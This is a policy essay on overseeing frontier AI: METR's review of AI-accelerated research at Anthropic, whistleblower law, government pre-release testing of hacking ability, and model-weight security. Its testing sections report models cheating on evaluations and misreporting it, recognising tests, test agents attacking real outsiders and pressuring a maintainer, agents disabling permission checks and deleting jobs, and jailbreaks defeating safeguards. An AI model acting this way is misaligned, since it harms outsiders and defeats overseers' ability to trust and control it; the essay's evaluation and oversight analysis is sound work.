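METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

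METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Progress on the index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

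When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for about 80% of it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

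METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take some of the findings on trust, although METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists the removed material, which includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

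METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. But METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would not face this risk.

Despite these restrictions, the access revealed details missing from the public report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

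The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects a speed-up of that size and can plausibly attribute it to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

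In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. A California official who received only a summary would have had little chance of noticing either problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence. Giving a competent agency a standing right to read unredacted reports would be better, because it would apply to every leading developer and would not depend on Congress taking an interest.

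### OpenAI's dismissals and the protection of whistleblowers

Outside assessors rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Both accounts appear in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

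It isn't clear from these public statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, particularly secrets that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But a company that wanted to punish a critic could give the same explanation. In either case, other employees may become more cautious, and the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

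SB 53 has a sensible procedure for disputes over whether a company dismissed an employee for making a protected disclosure. The employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. The employee can ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime, and can recover legal fees if they win. Large developers must also give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on what the company has done.

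SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They apply only to disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate. METR is none of these, so if the dispute really was about communication with METR, the law would probably not have protected that communication, even if everything the researchers said was true and important.

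The definition probably includes many safety researchers, but not an engineer in another department who discovers that an agent has escaped. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a violation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Employees who are covered are protected if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which is a very high threshold. A concern about another breach the size of the Medicare one might meet neither condition.

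Still, the second ground improves on ordinary whistleblower law. CSET cites an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies complained that the usual protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

Legislators could fairly easily extend the list to outside assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements with the developer. This would add little risk of leaks, because the company has already agreed to let these people see sensitive material. Without such protection, an assessor could conduct fifteen staff interviews and learn nothing useful. CSET adds that governments might pay whistleblowers, as they do in some other sectors, to offset the likely damage to their careers.

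### Paperwork, secrets and silence

A common objection to disclosure laws is that companies will produce long documents that change nothing. SB 53 is open to this criticism because, according to another California Assembly analysis, it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but not to let them decide how thoroughly to look for risks. SB 53 requires summaries of "any" assessment of the risk from internal use and sets no minimum standard for that assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this encourages companies to assess less. Requiring companies to answer a few set questions, and having an outside assessor check the answers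 against the raw data, would probably be more useful than requiring longer frameworks.

Companies also fear that reports will expose their secrets. Anthropic defended its redactions by saying they protected information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious concern for anyone worried about the pace of AI, since a very informative public report might speed up the race between developers. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Confidential reports are exempt from public records requests.

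If anything, California keeps too much from other parts of government. The law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' disclosures to the federal government. The summaries about internal use are among the documents most likely to contain something that matters for national security, but the law doesn't mention forwarding them, and it limits access to them to staff who need to know.

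Federal officials have been even more secretive. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the White House decided to keep its framework for voluntary testing secret and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI did publish its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so any such instruction was not absolute. De Mooy points to export controls as a better precedent. For decades, the government published the thresholds, such as encryption strength, and kept its assessment methods classified. She recommends publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

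The hardest problem is that companies may benefit from staying silent. Each of OpenAI's 19 cases gave journalists and politicians a reason to criticise it, while a competitor that published nothing might look safer. Companies can still disclose substantial information voluntarily. In August, OpenAI also revealed that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for hacking and that it had paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026). But a company that already faces criticism for what it discloses has good reason to want its rivals to disclose as much. This may partly explain why OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

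Compulsory reporting removes much of the disadvantage, provided that it covers near misses as well as disasters. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents without naming the companies, which should make it easier for them to be candid. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may often guess which company an incident came from. Anonymity also doesn't help if a company avoids finding out about incidents. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that rarely reads its agents' logs will have very little to report. Legislators could require developers to monitor their agents, and start the period when a company with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident.

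## Testing models before and after release

Officials who depend on a company's reports learn only what the company noticed and chose to share. They can check some of the developer's claims by testing the model themselves. Britain's AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models. Government tests follow roughly the same steps each time, and a mistake at any step can make the result misleading.

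### Choosing a threat and getting access

"Is this model dangerous?" is too vague a question to test, so testers need a narrower one. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* examined whether the model could take over a company's network by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack. That test leaves out a lot, because a model that fails it might still greatly help a skilled hacker.

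The testers then need access to the model, which only the developer can give if the model is closed. AISI can switch off the classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests) on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to find out what a model could do for someone who got past them. But in a study published in July 2026, it could not read all the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In May 2026 leading American companies agreed to submit models to CAISI before release, but the administration did not disclose the terms, according to DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much CAISI's testers get to see.

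### Setting the tasks

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, and a real attack combines dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

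The network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

The model failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not mean factories and power stations were safe. The model got stuck on the ordinary computers that come before the industrial ones, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial computers.

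The tasks should also be new to the model, because its training data may have included published questions and their answers. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. It committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop any that gave inconvenient results. The model was about eight months behind the best American models by CAISI's figures, but about two months behind by DeepSeek's own. CAISI's estimate is more credible, because a developer can pick which benchmarks to publish. Still, CAISI chose the benchmarks itself, and its mandate includes securing American dominance of international standards, so a second opinion from another country would be useful.

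### Getting the best out of the model

A test may underestimate a model if the testers do not draw out its full ability, a task called elicitation. This requires giving the model suitable tools and instructions and enough time to work. Even small choices can affect the results. When CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10%.

The most important choice in a test is often how many tokens the model may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. To compare models over time, AISI uses a much smaller limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that without this limit, recent models succeed so often that the trend cannot be calculated. The limit is sensible for measuring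 the trend, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do. Governments should publish the token limit alongside the score and say whether the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

### Attacking the safeguards

Testing a model's abilities with its filters off doesn't show what an ordinary user could get from it, so CAISI tests safeguards separately, on the version available to the public. For hacking, it makes 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. It then tries 30 published jailbreaks and uses the one that works best against that model, as a real attacker would. Finally, it measures how much relevant detail the answers contain, since a model may agree to help and then write something useless. CAISI's biology test also measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, but it doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so a model that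 gave detailed but wrong answers would look dangerous.

A determined attacker can develop better jailbreaks than the published ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried on GPT-5.5. The test was useful because OpenAI learned of a serious flaw from people who did not want to exploit it. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Testing agreements should therefore reserve time for checking fixes.

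A handful of government testers will also miss tricks that thousands of users would find. Public competitions partly address this by letting many people attack real models in different ways. NIST reports that CAISI and AISI worked with several developers and Gray Swan, a security start-up, to analyse the results of one large competition.

### Comparing the result with something

A model's test score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so AISI timed human experts on over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and estimated how long they would need for the rest. It calculated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task leading models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend, but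 how much better is unclear because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Testers can also compare a new model with older ones on the same task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did this for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table combines its results on The Last Ones with AISI's earlier results.

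| Model | Attempts that completed the attack | Average progress through the 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier. CAISI had found a similar lag of about four months in GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

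To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model gets a number for ability and each task a number for difficulty, chosen to fit all the results as closely as possible. The chance of success is then

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, Opus would succeed about three-quarters of the time. But the gap in overall scores can differ from the gap in the skill an official cares about. DeepSeek V4 did slightly better than Opus on one science benchmark (74% against 72%) and much worse on a hacking benchmark (32% against 46%).

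### Reporting in time and testing again

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, while there was still time to act on it. They found that the model never achieved full control of its target in 41 tasks based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average, but that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes labelled the assessment preliminary, and its overall hacking score was based on a single benchmark, but defenders were probably better off with it than with a more precise report in September.

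A test result applies only to the version tested. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved later in training. It completed The Last Ones six times out of ten and the previously unsolved Cooling Tower three times out of ten. The product's name had not changed, so a rule requiring tests only for "new models" could have missed the improvement. Developers also add tools and alter safeguards after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes one way to handle this: retrying jailbreaks from previous rounds on each new model. Governments could likewise repeat their own tests whenever a company makes a substantial change.

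Some faults will appear only when many people use a model, so testing after release has to include monitoring as well as laboratory work. NIST's guide AI 800-4 describes current practices and difficulties in monitoring.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true chance of a dangerous failure is *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

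(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, the chance of passing every run is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so a model that fails 1% of the time will still pass the whole test about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% level of confidence, 300 clean runs therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about 10,000 failures.

If a model completes *n* test runs without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean runs. This is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but much harder for long tasks. If each run used 100 million tokens, testing one version of one model in a single scenario would take 3 trillion tokens, which would cost $3 million at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens.

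Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. So the two versions of Mythos Preview might have been equally good at The Last Ones, with the later one scoring higher by chance. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. NIST argues in another document, AI 800-3, that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis, which would help readers spot such problems.

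The bigger problem is the assumption that runs are independent and resemble real use. If testers repeat one request 300 times, they learn a lot about that request and little about others. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. A model might refuse 9,999 out of 10,000 malicious requests, then comply with almost all of them once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online. GPT-5.5's safeguards had this kind of weakness, which no number of ordinary clean runs would have revealed.

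### Models that cheat or recognise a test

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model AISI examined sometimes cheated, meaning it broke a task's rules or went outside its scope to reach the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If testers don't notice the cheating, they will credit the model with an ability it doesn't have.

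Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI uses a second AI system to look for cheating and has people read transcripts before it publishes results. It believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published figures, but cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. These checks take time, and AISI warns that evaluators who have to work quickly may not be able to do enough of them to get a reliable result.

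A model that recognises a test can cause the opposite mistake, because it may behave better than it would in real use. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name and worked out part of its research schedule, despite precautions. This shows how hard it is to hide from a capable model that it is being tested, though not that the agent changed its behaviour as a result.

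### When a test harms outsiders

A realistic hacking test can also be dangerous. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents working on a simulated network had also acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, as was common practice. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

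In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but found that the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on July 25. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI was partly to blame because it had set up the task wrongly in some runs, making it appear impossible to complete within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is now restricting internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Other governments that want to test hacking ability will need similar protections, which will add to the cost.

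The incident also makes simple statistics on the 122 runs unreliable, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Testers who want to treat runs as separate trials have to make sure that nothing carries over from one run to the next.

### Measurements by other organisations

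Governments can use evidence from others as well as their own. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. Irregular depended on OpenAI's cooperation, as METR did on Anthropic's.

Other tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a result can depend on the scenario. OpenAI found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But in September, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, since a model may improve at most tasks and get worse at one kind. The second result is more important to a government worried about hacking, and the company's general assessment would not have revealed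 it.

### Testing under Executive Order 14409

The US order of June 2, 2026 made government testing of hacking ability into a national procedure, though only for companies that agree to take part. Section 3, in the text published by the Federal Register, provides for the following steps:

1. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified hacking benchmark and a threshold.
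2. A developer may ask whether a model still under development crosses the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

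The last step is the most promising. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs banks and water systems, the operators of those systems benefit from using it before attackers do. Finding those flaws is more useful than only giving the model a score.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer less and still follow the order. An earlier version would have allowed 90, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. Thirty days is probably enough to detect a striking new ability, since AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in about a week. But it leaves little time to find a weakness in the safeguards, wait for the company to fix it and test the new version.

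Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no passing score and does not require models to be retested after release. On paper, a company that gets a bad result is therefore as free to release its model as before, although critics say the scheme has become licensing in practice. CAISI's separate agreements with companies also cover biological and chemical weapons, which the order's benchmark does not, and NIST makes CAISI responsible for unclassified evaluations. The United States therefore has two voluntary testing programmes that partly overlap.

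### The framework of August 2026

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is unclassified but not public.

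The next day, representatives of more than ten companies met officials at the White House. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that the administration would disclose the details only to companies at the meeting. Those present were still discussing whether to meet again to settle the details, so calling the framework "final" may have been an exaggeration. No single department or official was in charge of dealing with the companies. By September 10 the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

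The tests would also reportedly not cover open-weight models for the time being. This is a serious gap, because testing before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The exemption covers American companies, which the government could at least ask to submit their models. An American developer could publish the weights of an excellent hacking model without offering it for review and still comply with the framework. The exemption probably matters less for Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit their models anyway, and CAISI can download and test those models after release.

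It makes sense to keep the questions on a hacking test secret, but not the number of days allowed, which office is responsible or what rights a company has if it disagrees with a result. Publishing these rules would help smaller companies that were not at the meeting.

### Setting and applying the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark has a flaw, nobody outside the agency can catch it. A poorly designed task might make a harmless model look dangerous, or a small token budget might let a dangerous one pass.

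This criticism slightly overstates the director's freedom, since three departments share the work of developing the benchmark and the order requires the director to consult other officials. But they all belong to the executive branch, so the criticism is basically sound. AISI and CAISI have published enough about their methods for outsiders to criticise them, whereas criticising a classified benchmark in the same way requires special access.

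Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term research for the government. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so NIST would publish them. Without criteria, a bank that the government turned down couldn't tell whether the reason was its security or its lack of connections.

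The proposal is practical because it needs no new institution. Its weakness is that the suggested centres, though independent of the companies, would not be entirely independent of the NSA, whose benchmark they would be checking. They depend on the Pentagon for money, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Letting assessors report disagreements to Congress in a classified annex would help.

On September 30, six leading companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. These audits would not address Liu's concern, however, because the auditors would be checking the developer rather than the government's benchmark.

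### American and British access

The United States and Britain agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. Later that year their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they evaluated Kimi K3. Working together saves effort and lets one team check the other's results, which is valuable when a small change in method can alter a score. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21% on the Chrome benchmark in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

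In September 2026 the United States asked to test new models before AISI does. There is a reasonable case for this. The leading developers are American, and the NSA may know things about foreign attackers that it can't share quickly. A government also has an interest in limiting how many people can use a powerful hacking model before defenders are ready.

Giving American officials the first turn at testing would mainly hurt Britain's AISI. Suppose a company allows 30 days for all testing, and American officials use the first 20. AISI would have ten days left, and might receive a version that the company had already changed. If the company had to delay its release to give AISI more time, it would have a new reason to leave AISI out. AISI has no legal power to demand access, so its access depends on companies continuing to find its work worthwhile.

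Losing early British tests would also hurt the United States. The public would learn less, because AISI has published detailed results on American models while the NSA's benchmark is classified. American officials would lose an independent check on their results. The two governments could avoid most of these losses by testing at the same time. American testers might get a few days' head start on classified questions, and both teams would then receive the same version of the model and exchange results before release.

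### What the tests can answer

Tests can already show that a model has a dangerous ability. When Mythos Preview took over a simulated network and AISI's staff checked how it had done so, they had direct evidence that the model could carry out that kind of attack. Failures on further attempts would not invalidate that evidence. Tests can also show that a model is better than its predecessor at a given task, or that a particular jailbreak defeats its safeguards. Governments now have the methods to show these things for hacking, often within weeks.

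A negative result is much weaker evidence. If a model fails a test, testers know only that they did not find the ability with the tools, budget and time they had. The next version may succeed, or the same version may succeed with ten times as many tokens. For biological weapons, testers have to rely on questions and harmless substitute tasks, so even a high score leaves doubt about what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

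No existing test can establish that a model is safe. That would require evidence about every important use, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and about how the model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Safety also depends on things outside the model, such as whether a thief can copy its weights and whether hospitals have patched their software. A government can sensibly require stronger safeguards when a test finds a dangerous ability, but it should not certify a model as safe because a test found nothing.

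## Protecting models from theft and sabotage

Most of the measures described so far depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. A government can ask a company to filter dangerous requests or delay a release, but someone who has copied the weights can ignore both measures. Anthropic (2026) argues in a June policy framework that even a model that is safe to deploy is unsafe if someone can steal it.

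Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. By then, according to RAND, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly.

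An intruder might prefer to sabotage a model rather than steal it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in a war. The backdoor wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has less reason than the public to look for it. One defence is to check that the right model is running. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype that tests whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This would detect swapped weights but not corrupted training data, because the company would be checking for weights that were trained on that data.

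### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
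| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Attacks that such an agency can carry out over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of attacks that matter most to them |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another, because an attacker only needs one way in. Strong encryption is little help if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a badly protected server.

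RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Most attacks by such states never become public, so the public record can't settle the disagreement. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

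The levels also become harder to reach as attackers improve. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) finds that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state-sponsored hackers had over individuals. A company that barely met SL3 in 2024 and has not changed its security since would probably fall short today.

### Where the leading developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which may be slightly generous to Anthropic. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that its protections are meant to stop non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not states or insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

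*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's next report, repeats Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can currently protect its weights against such insiders and the most sophisticated state attacks. Anthropic can't know its competitors' defences in detail, but its admission that its own fall short is credible because it is embarrassing.

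In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models that could be dangerously misused. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets a new "Security Level 2+", which combines RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. OpenAI tightened its controls while developing Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as its first model with a critical level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights among the changes.

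These standards are lower than SL4, the level Anthropic recommends for the whole industry according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy.

### How long state-proof security would take

CSET warned that it could take years to develop even the option of security that withstands attacks by states. This is because customers need to use the models that developers have to guard, so the weights must be on machines that exchange data with the outside world all day. CSET therefore recommends research into secure ways for customers to use a model. RAND's SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using them, and RAND said that protecting them during that use needed further research.

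Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort lasting two or three years. The government would first study whether a highly secure AI data centre is feasible, then build small prototypes that could run models but not train them. By a rough estimate, the full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which would put the project closer in scale to a weapons programme than to ordinary cybersecurity spending.

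Anthropic's experience suggests that money is not the only constraint. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not concentrated on physical security to match. Progress was faster than the company had expected, but a prototype without guards and secure buildings is still far from SL5.

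The roadmap sets a target of July 1, 2027 for major security improvements to Anthropic's internal systems. It also says AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, a model that capable, and therefore most worth stealing, would exist before Anthropic had finished the defences it already knows how to build.

### Fewer people, fewer machines and better checks

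The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights and keep fewer copies. RAND's SL2 already requires companies to store weights only on servers, but a speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept them on researchers' laptops. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A partial solution is to have researchers use software that can run experiments on the weights but can't copy them. At Anthropic, a second employee must also approve requests for access.

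These limits have to apply to AI agents too. The analysis of Anthropic's August report describes an agent that an employee ran on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to launch more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. These agents weren't monitored, so staff discovered the problem only from the damage. Anthropic believes it was an accident but has no record to confirm this. A malicious insider could have used the same gap.

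Hardware can protect weights from people who already have access to the system. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts data only within a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered this a promising next step, but it was not ready for commercial use in 2024.

Vetting reduces the risk of hiring a spy. Nevo wants federal agencies to develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Employment law might have to change first. Screening is also slow and might drive away foreign researchers that companies need, so it makes more sense for the few people who can access the weights than for all employees.

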